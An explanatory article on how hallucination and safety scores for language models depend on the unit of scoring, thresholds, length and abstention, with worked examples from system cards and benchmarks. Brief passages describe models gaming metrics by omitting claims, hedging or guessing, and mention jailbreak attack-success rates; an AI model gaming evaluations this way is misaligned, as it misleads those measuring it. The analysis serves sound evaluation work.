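# How the unit of scoring and the rarity of errors change which AI model looks safest

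## What a safety score is built from

A language model's safety score measures how often its output goes wrong in a test, usually as a percentage. The output may contain a hallucination, which is a statement that is false or unsupported by the source material, or it may help with a harmful request, such as one for a phishing website. Developers publish both kinds of score when they release a model, and researchers publish them in tables that rank many models. Each score combines hundreds or thousands of judgements about particular words, statements or replies. There is more than one reasonable way to combine them, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

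The company Vectara's hallucination leaderboard is a simple example of how a safety score is built. Vectara asks every model to summarize each article in the same private set. A second model, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), scores each summary between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of articles with such a summary.

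The ranking compares generators, the models that write the summaries. HHEM is a detector, a model or rule that flags outputs or parts of outputs as errors. A detector that scores generators in an evaluation is called a judge.

Researchers also rank detectors, which makes the literature easy to misread. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares detectors on four question-answering datasets, using a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of good answers from bad scores 100. The openly released version of HHEM averages 67.5, while another detector, HDM-2-3B, averages 79.2. These scores show which tool finds errors best, but they don't directly show which generator makes the fewest errors.

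### One sentence at six levels

Suppose an article reports that a town library opened in 1934, holds 60,000 books and charges no fees. An AI model summarises it as "The town library opened in 1943, holds 60,000 books and charges no fees." Only the date is wrong, so the error rate depends on whether we score the whole sentence or each claim in it.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, the sentence has 13 tokens and one is wrong, an error rate of 7.7%. Token error rates tend to look small because the denominator includes "the" and "and", which can hardly be false. A token-level detector gives each token a score and flags the token as an error if its score is above a threshold. To score a whole answer, the evaluator needs a pooling rule, which combines several judgements or scores into one. *CORTEX* (2026), a token-level detector, gives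 each answer the highest score among its tokens.

A span is a continuous stretch of text, and it can be hard to decide where an error begins and ends. The annotation rubric in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for the smallest span that contains the error, which would be "1943". Another annotator might mark "opened in 1943". If a detector marks only "1943" (4 characters) and the reference is "opened in 1943" (14 characters), a metric that requires identical boundaries gives 0. The F1 score over characters, which balances how much of the marking is correct against how much of the reference it covers, gives 0.44. A metric that only requires the marking to lie inside the reference gives 1.

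Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, found the same spread in human annotations. They took 376 cases in which one annotator's marks fell inside the wider area that the other annotators had collectively marked. These cases averaged 0.03 under exact matching, 0.61 under character F1, and 1.00 under their own containment metric, which gives 1.00 to any such case by definition. They report that a detector can also get 1.00 on this metric by marking one character inside each reference span, which covers only about 3% of the erroneous text.

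Span scoring also has trouble with omissions, because a missing fact leaves no text to mark. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) studies the answers models write after calling an outside tool, and it labels omissions for the whole answer instead of marking a span.

A claim is a single checkable statement. The library sentence makes three, so the rate is now one in three, or 33%. A finer splitter might also count "the library has opened" and "the library holds books" as claims, and the same mistake would then give a rate of one in five. Belikova and Rykov treat splitting as part of the measurement, because the rules for dividing a response into claims and for dropping statements that nobody could check determine the denominator. The threshold at this level is how much evidence a claim needs to pass, for instance whether partial support is enough. Evaluators also have to choose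 a pooling method. They can calculate one rate across all claims from all responses, or calculate a rate for each response and average those.

The most common way to pool errors at the response level is the any-error rule, which counts a response as failed if it contains even one error. The library summary fails under this rule, so its failure rate is one out of one. *TRUE* (2022), which put 11 older datasets into a common format, applies the rule where annotators had judged summaries sentence by sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports whether a response contains any factual error, along with a narrower measure of whether the model repeats the error a user had flagged.

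The main alternative is to average the sentence scores, which can hide an unsupported sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that scores each sentence of a summary by its strongest support in the document, then averages those scores. In the paper's worked example, three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives a mean of 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, the summary passes even though the document supports almost nothing in its last sentence, whereas it would fail if the lowest score were used.

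A conversation's score also depends on which replies are counted. Suppose a model gives seven replies and only the third is unsafe. An evaluator who looks only at the final reply calls the conversation safe, one who counts replies reports that 86% were safe, and one who applies an any-error rule calls the whole conversation unsafe. OpenAI looks at the final reply in its standard evaluations, but in its simulated mental-health conversations it reports the share of assistant messages that comply with policy. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, gives each dialogue a single label, which is unsafe if the model "materially exhibits" the harmful behaviour under test, with the word "materially" setting the threshold.

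*DailySafe* (2026) is unusually explicit about timing and its denominator. It counts unsafe guidance even when the guidance is later corrected, but does not count a reply as unsafe because of evidence that arrived afterward. The denominator is always 195 cases, so a case on which the judge returns no valid verdict lowers the generator's safety rate.

Finally, a generator may answer the same prompt differently each time, because most systems choose their words with some randomness. The one-shot rate is the average chance of an error on a single attempt, and the any-of-10 rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of ten attempts goes wrong. If one of ten attempts at a prompt is unsafe, the one-shot rate for that prompt is 10% and the any-of-10 rate is 100%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack success rate, the usual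 figure in red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). This rate is the share of attack goals that testers met, not the share of attacks that worked, so an evaluator can raise it by allowing more tries per goal. OpenAI's card states one such figure from the defender's side. An attacker gets a set number of tries, and the model fails if any of its answers is unsafe.

Belikova and Rykov write these conversions into the definition of a detector's score:

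S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

Here d is the detector, B the benchmark, ℓ the benchmark's label for an item, and ℓ̂ the detector's output, converted to the same form as the label by thresholding, splitting or pooling. The metric μ compares ℓ̂ with ℓ, and E averages the result over the benchmark's items. A score therefore depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and two scores are comparable only if all these parts are similar enough in both.

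### Four cells and the rates that come from them

Most choices of μ start from a confusion table, which sorts items by their true label and the label the detector gave them. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 claims, 50 of which are errors. An error is the "positive" case, meaning the case the detector is meant to find.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
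| Not an error | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of errors (50 in 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of true errors that the detector flags (40 in 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of non-errors that the detector wrongly flags (95 in 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (40 in 135, or about 30%), and it is low mainly because errors are rare.

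The detector in the table has a plain accuracy of 89.5%, but that figure is nearly useless because a detector that never flags anything would get 95%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with one minus the false positive rate. It comes to 85% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags. Laban and colleagues chose it because their six datasets differ widely in class imbalance, the gap in frequency between errors and non-errors. Used as a judge, the detector in the table would report an error rate of 13.5% for a generator whose true rate is 5%.

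All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. Two common summaries don't require choosing one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen non-error. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. It equals the prevalence for a detector that guesses at random.

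Much of the literature on factual summaries treats consistency, rather than error, as the positive class. Laban and colleagues label consistent summaries positive, and HHEM's scale runs the same way, from 0 for hallucination to 1 for factual consistency, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Errors are then the negative class, and they are often but not always rare. The share of consistent summaries in the *SummaC* datasets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%, so in some of them nearly every summary contains an error.

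Reversing which class counts as positive changes some metrics but not others. If "not an error" becomes the positive class in the table above, precision rises from 30% to 99% (855 in 865), though the detector is the same. Balanced accuracy stays at 85%. AUROC also stays the same, as *TRUE* notes in a footnote, but AUPRC changes, and the AUPRC expected from random guessing rises from 5% to 95%.

Newer work on detection often treats the error as the positive class. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports precision and recall for the unfaithful class, and *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, recasts its results with hallucination as the positive class. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) study models that extract clauses from contracts, and they instead use "positive" to mean that the clause is present, so a false positive is a clause the model made up.

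### When the same answers give two rankings

In a hypothetical example, two models each write 10 responses with 10 claims in each. Model A makes 5 errors, all in one response, while Model B makes 4, each in a different response.

| | Wrong claims | Error rate per claim | Responses with an error | Error rate per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 100 | 5% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Model B | 4 of 100 | 4% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

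Per claim, B is safer. Per response, A is safer, and by a wide margin. Nobody has made a mistake in either column. The claim rate describes how much of the text is false, and the response rate describes how often a reader meets a response with something false in it. A's errors sit together and B's are spread out, and only the second measure registers the difference. (All the responses here have the same length; longer ones have more chances to contain an error.)

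This is a strict rank reversal, because the outputs and labels are the same and only the summary differs. Yadav and Gurugubelli's results contain a real example. They tested four models on finding 41 types of clause in 510 contracts. Of the clauses it reported that were actually in the contract, gemini-3-flash got the content wrong in 50.9%, the lowest rate of the four. When the count also includes reported clauses that were not in the contract, its rate rises to 65.5%, the highest of the four, and gpt-5.2 has the lowest at 62.4%. Gemini-3-flash reported a clause in 19.1% of the cases where there was none. But it also missed few real clauses, so it ranks first again on a third measure, the share of real clauses that a model both found and reported correctly.

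Moving a threshold can have the same effect. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) assigns a match score to each reference a model supplies and counts the reference as real if it scores 80 or above. Lowering the cut-off to 65 moves llama4-maverick from fourth place to second and GPT-5-nano from second to fifth, while GPT-5-mini stays first. Some references change label, but the outputs and their match scores stay the same, so anyone with the scores can redo the calculation.

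A ranking can also change because the test changed, rather than the unit of scoring. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), GLM-4-32B ranks sixth on single requests and first in longer conversations. The models faced different prompts and wrote different answers, so both rankings may be correct, each for a different ability. *CompanionSafe* reports unsafe rates for dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns, but it generates all 1,300 dialogues afresh at each length, so differences between those rates may also come from the change in dialogues.

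Changing the judge also changes the test, because it replaces the labels. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put attack success at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. The order flips because the two judges label the attacks differently, not because of how the results are summarized, so someone has to find out which judge is wrong.

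Rank reversals are easier to investigate if the evaluator kept the individual labels, but evaluators often don't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. The logged data were not enough for their own case study, so they had to rerun the experiments.

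## Choosing the unit: wrong claims or responses with any error

Models A and B in the earlier example wrote responses of equal length, so they differed only in how their errors were spread across responses. Real models also differ in response length, and each extra claim is another chance for an error. Under the any-error rule, a model that is more accurate per claim can therefore rank below a less accurate one just because its responses are longer.

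Suppose a response makes n claims, and each has the same probability p of being wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one wrong claim makes the others neither more nor less likely to be wrong. A single claim is right with probability 1 − p, and all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The response fails in every other case:

P(response fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A terse model that makes 10 claims per response and gets 3% of them wrong will have at least one error in 26% of its responses. A thorough model that makes 30 claims per response and gets 1.5% of them wrong will have at least one error in 36%. The thorough model has half the error rate per claim but looks worse when scored by response.

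The two models would have the same share of responses with any error if the thorough one made about 20 claims. As a rule of thumb, when error rates are low, a model that halves its claim error rate can make about twice as many claims before a larger share of its responses contain an error.

On very long outputs, the any-error rule barely separates models. In a document with 500 claims, a model with a 1% claim error rate fails 99% of the time. A model with a 0.5% rate makes half as many mistakes but still fails 92% of the time.

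### Why errors cluster, and what that does to the rate

Errors in a response are usually not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. A model that confuses two people with the same name at the start of a biography will probably get the birthplace, employer and prizes wrong too. Errors are also more common in answers to harder questions.

The terse model makes 10 claims per response and gets 3% of all its claims wrong. If 90% of its prompts are easy, with a claim error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 21%, the average is still 3%. But about 10% of its responses to easy prompts and 91% of its responses to hard ones now contain an error, which comes to 18% overall instead of 26%.

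A simple identity covers every case, with no assumption about independence:

share of responses that fail = (wrong claims per response) ÷ (wrong claims per failing response)

The terse model averages 0.3 wrong claims per response. If each failing response contains exactly one wrong claim, 30% of responses fail. If each contains three, 10% fail, and if every claim in a failing response is wrong, only 3% fail. A 3% claim error rate can therefore mean that anywhere from 3% to 30% of responses fail. The independence formula gives a result near the top of that range because rare independent errors seldom occur in the same response.

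Uneven length has a similar but weaker effect. If half the terse model's responses make 2 claims and half make 18, the average is still 10, but the formula gives a failure rate of 24%. Many of the errors occur together in the long responses, and a response with several errors counts as only one failure.

If two models write responses of the same fixed length and their errors are independent, the claim rate and the response rate must rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only if the models differ in response length or in how their errors cluster, or if the evaluator counts different errors in the two measures. All three matter in the best-documented real case.

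### o3 and GPT-4o in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both units for four models. OpenAI gave the models web browsing and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors. The claim rate is the share of claims with a minor or major error, and the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

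In the table below, the claim error rate, number of correct claims and major-error rate come from OpenAI's chart. The other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Claims with an error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 29% | 4.8% |
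| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 70% | 22.0% |

o3, an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, beats GPT-4o on wrong claims and loses to it on responses with a major error. The number of claims accounts for the direction of the change. o3 makes about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8, so o3 gets a slightly smaller share of its claims wrong and still produces more wrong claims per response.

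The independence formula puts the models in the right order but greatly overestimates their error rates, predicting 70% for o3 where OpenAI reports 22%. The gap could exist because OpenAI's rate counts only responses with major errors. If errors were independent and about 22% of them were major, the formula would reproduce the reported rates for both o3 and GPT-4o. The whole gap could also come from errors clustering in the same responses. If every error were major, a failing response from either model would have to contain about five wrong claims. Both explanations probably contribute, since five wrong claims would be a lot in a typical response of eight or nine. The published figures can't separate them, because OpenAI included minor errors when scoring claims but not when scoring responses.

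That mismatch also makes this rank reversal harder to interpret than the one between Models A and B. Both columns cover the same outputs, but the unit and the severity threshold change together. o3 could in principle have lost because a larger share of its errors were major, rather than because it wrote more.

The gaps behind the reversal are also very small, at 0.2 percentage points on claims and 1.4 points on responses. Even if all claims were independent, an evaluator would need more than 200,000 per model for a 0.2-point gap to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and claims from the same response are not independent. The response gap would require nearly 7,000 responses per model. The grader adds further uncertainty. Humans who checked the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time, although OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended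 to catch more real errors than the humans did. The safest reading is that o3 and GPT-4o were about equally prone to factual errors.

OpenAI compares each GPT-5 model with its predecessor and never ranks those two models against each other. Both GPT-5 models improve by either unit, but by different amounts. gpt-5-thinking has a 65% lower claim error rate than o3 and 78% fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-main against GPT-4o, the reductions are 26% and 44%. Some of gpt-5-main's larger gain at the response level may be because it makes fewer claims per response, about 6.5 compared with GPT-4o's 7.8.

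### What later OpenAI cards report

OpenAI has kept changing which of the two measures it publishes. According to a news report by Lyubimova, the card for GPT-5.2 gave both, and the models ranked in the same order on each. GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking and 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Splitting responses into more claims could explain the fall, because it would enlarge the denominator, but it would not explain the rise. Something else probably changed as well, such as the prompts, the grading or the model version. Whatever the cause, comparing claim rates from different cards means comparing different measurements.

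OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a clear example of the length effect. The evaluation uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, so the prompts are unusually likely to produce mistakes. GPT-5.5's individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

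The identity above gives a rough estimate of how many more claims GPT-5.5 makes per response. If OpenAI means that the claim error rate fell by 23%, and if failing responses contain as many wrong claims as before, the increase is about 26%. (Read literally, OpenAI's phrase means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right on these prompts.) GPT-5.5 does better on both measures, so the ranking stays the same. But a buyer who saw only the claim figure would expect a much bigger improvement in daily use than one who saw only the response figure.

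In May 2026 OpenAI published both measures for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The response measure now counted any factual error, not just major ones, which made the two measures more alike. This change also made the response measure more sensitive to length, since one trivial error is now enough to fail a long answer.

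OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, drops the share of claims that are wrong. It keeps the share of responses with any error, alongside the measure of whether a model repeats an error the user has flagged. OpenAI reported the share of wrong claims again in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT. In that card, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three prompt sets. In September, OpenAI again left out the share of wrong claims for GPT-6 Astra.

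Without a claim rate or a count of claims, a reader can't tell whether a model improved by being more accurate or by saying less. The flagged-error measure partly avoids this problem because it checks for one known mistake per conversation, so making more claims doesn't give a model more chances to fail. However, it doesn't count new errors the model introduces. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

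OpenAI does correct for length in another part of its cards, where the correction changes how the models rank. In HealthBench, judges grade answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so here length raises the score instead of lowering it. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much of the score came from length alone, and subtracted it. It leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and, on the main version of the test, subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for each further 500 characters.

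The GPT-5.5 card gives HealthBench scores for five models before and after a penalty for length. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, has the highest score before the penalty (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). GPT-5, whose answers averaged 2,904 characters, drops from 63.1 to 57.7 but moves into first place. Both rankings use the same answers and grades. The straight-line penalty is debatable because it deducts as much for 500 characters of useful warning as for 500 characters of padding. Ignoring length is also a choice that affects the ranking, since it would put GPT-5.1 first.

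### How long-form factuality metrics treat length

Researchers faced this problem earlier, when they began scoring long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies, broke each one into short "atomic facts" and checked them against Wikipedia. A response's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its responses. They call this factual precision, which here means the share of a generator's claims that are true, not the share of a detector's flags that are right.

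Precision favours short answers. A biography with three safe facts scores 100%, while one with 50 facts and three mistakes scores 94%, although most readers would learn more from the second. The code released with *FActScore* partly corrects for this by shrinking the score of any response with fewer than 10 facts. A response with five facts, all correct, keeps 37% of its score. The penalty disappears at 10 facts, so the code discourages one-line answers but doesn't reward writing 50 facts instead of 15.

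Averaging error rates over responses can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model writes two responses, the first with 2 claims and the second with 98, and gets one claim wrong in each. Another model writes two responses of 50 claims and gets two wrong in each. Across all claims, the first model has an error rate of 2% and the second 4%. If the evaluator instead calculates a rate for each response and averages them, the first model's rate is about 26%, because the single mistake in its two-claim response counts as 50%. The second model's rate is still 4%. Both methods produce a "claim-level error rate", so a reader can't tell from the label alone which model would come first.

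Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tried to reward completeness as well. Their tool, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits a response into facts, drops the irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google searches. The score they compute from the results, F1@K, needs an assumption about how many facts a reader wants, and K is that number. If a response contains T relevant facts and the searches support S of them, then

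precision P = S ÷ T

recall R = S ÷ K, capped at 1

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Recall here is the number of supported facts in a response as a share of K, the number wanted. Once a response has K supported facts, adding more doesn't raise its recall.

The ranking can depend on the choice of K. For example, a cautious model might state 20 facts, 19 of them supported, while an expansive model states 60, 48 of them supported.

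| | Precision | F1@20 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 95% | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Expansive model | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The cautious model scores higher up to K = 22, and the expansive model scores higher from K = 23. A reader who wants 20 facts should therefore prefer the cautious model, and one who wants 60 should prefer the expansive one, even though it states 12 unsupported facts. Wei and colleagues reported results at K = 64, the median number of facts in the responses they collected, and at K = 178, the maximum. Neither figure measures how much a particular user wants to read. F1@K makes an assumption about length explicit, but it doesn't determine the right value of K. It also penalizes single errors very little. A response with 64 supported facts and one dangerous falsehood scores above 0.99 at K = 64.

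For its GPT-5 card, OpenAI uses questions from *FActScore* and from LongFact, the prompt set that Wei and colleagues introduced, but does not use F1@K. It has o3 list the relevant claims in each answer, then gives the claims back to o3 in batches of ten to mark as true, false or unsure using its browsing tool. OpenAI reports the error rate per claim, which gives no credit for additional true facts. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3, a larger improvement than the 65% reduction on ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

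*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in a way that is closer to how people now use them. It starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires models to cite a source for their factual statements. Its judge retrieves the cited material, including full documents, and checks whether it supports what the model wrote, so a statement counts as a hallucination if its source is real but doesn't support it. The strongest configuration in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Newer models have since replaced that one, so the figure is a better guide to the test's difficulty than to current accuracy. The paper also describes early errors that lead to more errors in later turns, so errors cluster within conversations.

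Length can distort a response-level score even when the extra claims are true. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about images. One of their measures judges the response as a whole, and two others split it into claims first. They found that the whole-response measure can penalise wordy models such as Gemini, because longer outputs are more likely to trigger its detectors. On the claim-level measures, Gemini did not appear substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT.

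Their comparison changes more than the unit, since the whole-response and claim-level measures also check answers differently. But arithmetic supports the concern. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true claims, the any-error rule fails a flawless response of 10 claims about 10% of the time and one of 30 claims about 26% of the time. Some of the rule's apparent severity towards long answers may therefore come from false alarms, and an evaluator can find out how much by having people check the flagged claims.

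### Matching the unit to the use

The any-error rule is still used where one mistake can spoil the whole product. One example is Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Artificial Analysis describes it on the page for its knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. AI agents carry out 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the benchmark also checks the work against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

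The obvious objection is that such a rule penalizes thoroughness. A memo with 40 sound points and one false one gets the same result as a memo with 20 false ones. A model can also improve its score by leaving out any claim that might be wrong, or by declining to answer at all. A bare any-error rate does nothing to prevent this, but Harvey LAB-AA limits the incentive because a memo that leaves out required points fails on the criteria.

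Defenders of the rule can reply that the reader may act on the one false claim. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented case can face sanctions even if every other citation is real, and an accurate paragraph on side effects doesn't protect a patient who takes the wrong dose. This reply is strong when the reader would have to check every claim to find the false one. It is much weaker when the error is trivial, which is why the words "material" and "major" matter so much in these rules. Without them, a misspelled street name in a long memo could count as much as an invented precedent.

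The reply also assumes that the shorter answer would have been safer for the reader, and that depends on what the reader does next. A user who asks one question and acts on the answer gets at least one error 26% of the time with the terse model (10 claims, 3% wrong) and 36% of the time with the thorough one (30 claims, 1.5% wrong). But a user who needs 30 facts has to ask the terse model three questions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across those three answers is 60%, compared with 36% for the thorough model's single answer.

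The claim rate is the better guide when the task fixes the amount of information. Someone filling a database with 10,000 company addresses needs the same number of facts whichever model they use, so the share of wrong facts determines how many bad entries they get. The response rate is the better guide when someone relies on the response as a whole, as with a legal brief or a discharge summary, and one serious error makes it unusable.

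Often, a response is useful in parts and each wrong claim does separate damage. The average number of wrong claims per response is then a better measure than either of these units. o3 does slightly worse than GPT-4o on it (1.12 against 1.01), but also gives the reader almost one more correct claim per response. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how harmful a wrong claim is compared with a missing one, and no scoring rule can settle that for every user.

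An evaluator who doesn't know how readers will use the answers can at least publish the claim error rate, the number of claims per response and the share of responses with an error, all using the same definition of an error. Readers can then work out the average number of wrong claims in a response that has any, and so whether a model's errors are spread across many responses or concentrated in a few. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lacked only one number needed for this calculation, the share of each model's claims that had a major error.

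## Counting refusals and answers of "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" has made no false claim. Responses like this are called abstentions, and a model can lower its error rate by abstaining more often, even if it knows nothing more. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count abstentions in the denominator and how much to penalize them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

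| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is ahead by two points on accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that leaderboards based on accuracy alone encourage this kind of guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and one that admits it doesn't know is certain to earn nothing.

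### Three measures from the same counts

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, takes abstention into account. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Models answer from memory, without tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). If N is the total number of questions, these counts give three measures:

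errors over all questions = i ÷ N

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis publishes this rate, the net score and accuracy. Readers can calculate the share of errors over all questions from these figures by multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right.

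Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right and 10 wrong, abstaining on the other 30. It errs on 10% of all questions, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right were errors. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still errs on 10% of all questions and its net score rises to 70. But its hallucination rate doubles to 50%, because the same 10 errors are now half of the 20 questions it didn't get right. The model looks much worse on this measure even though it has become more useful and no less honest.

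One advantage of the hallucination rate is that it isolates what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. If an evaluator adds 1,000 easy questions that every model gets right, every model's error rate over all questions falls, but the hallucination rates stay the same. This makes the hallucination rate useful for judging a model that will face harder questions than those on the test.

The drawback is that each model's rate covers a different set of questions. A model that knows more has fewer questions in the denominator, and they are probably harder. If two models have the same accuracy, all three measures must rank them in the same order. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) both got 39% right in the original paper, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 was better on every measure. When accuracy differs, the hallucination rate and errors over all questions can rank two models differently,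 and whenever they do, the less accurate model has the better hallucination rate.

The grading rules also affect the rate. For a question whose answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct. In another of the paper's examples, the model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right one. That response counts as not attempted. Both kinds of response are included in the denominator but don't count as errors, so vague or hedged answers can lower a model's hallucination rate.

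### The leaderboard in December 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a revised test, AA-Omniscience v1.1. In early December, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Argon was second, also at 4% after rounding, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%.

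Fable 5.2's accuracy minus its net score gives the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, 79 − 67 = 12%. It fails to give a correct answer on 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% at the high reasoning setting. It also gives enough figures to fill in the rows for two other models in the table below. The errors over all questions, Fable's hallucination rate and the accuracies of Opus and Argon are calculated from published figures, so some rows are off by a percentage point because of rounding.

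| Model and setting | Accuracy | Errors over all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 rank differently depending on the denominator. Fable makes fewer errors over all 3,000 questions in the test (12%, or about 360, against 17%, or about 520), but Opus has the lower hallucination rate (50% against 57%). Rounding in the published figures does not explain the reversal. Fable's hallucination rate is higher only because the rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, and Fable has many more of them.

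Carbon makes fewer errors than Fable by either measure, but the gap depends on the denominator. Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, while its error rate over all questions is about two and a half times as high. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at the medium reasoning setting and 11% at high, so a claim about Carbon needs to name the setting. At medium, Carbon answers fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

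Readers can easily mistake a hallucination rate for the chance that an answer is false. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls the model "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post from June, says GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2, based on AA-Omniscience rates of 86% and 28%. The post explains the measure correctly further down, but someone who read only the summary could think that GPT-5.5 gives three times as many wrong answers, which would be true only if both models had the same accuracy.

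The same post puts Claude Opus 4.8's hallucination rate at 36% and GLM-5.2's at 28%, but these rates alone don't show which model makes more errors overall. Opus 4.8 would make fewer if the share of questions it failed to answer correctly were less than 78% of GLM-5.2's share (28 ÷ 36). For instance, if GLM-5.2 got a quarter of the questions right, Opus 4.8 would need to get more than about 42% right.

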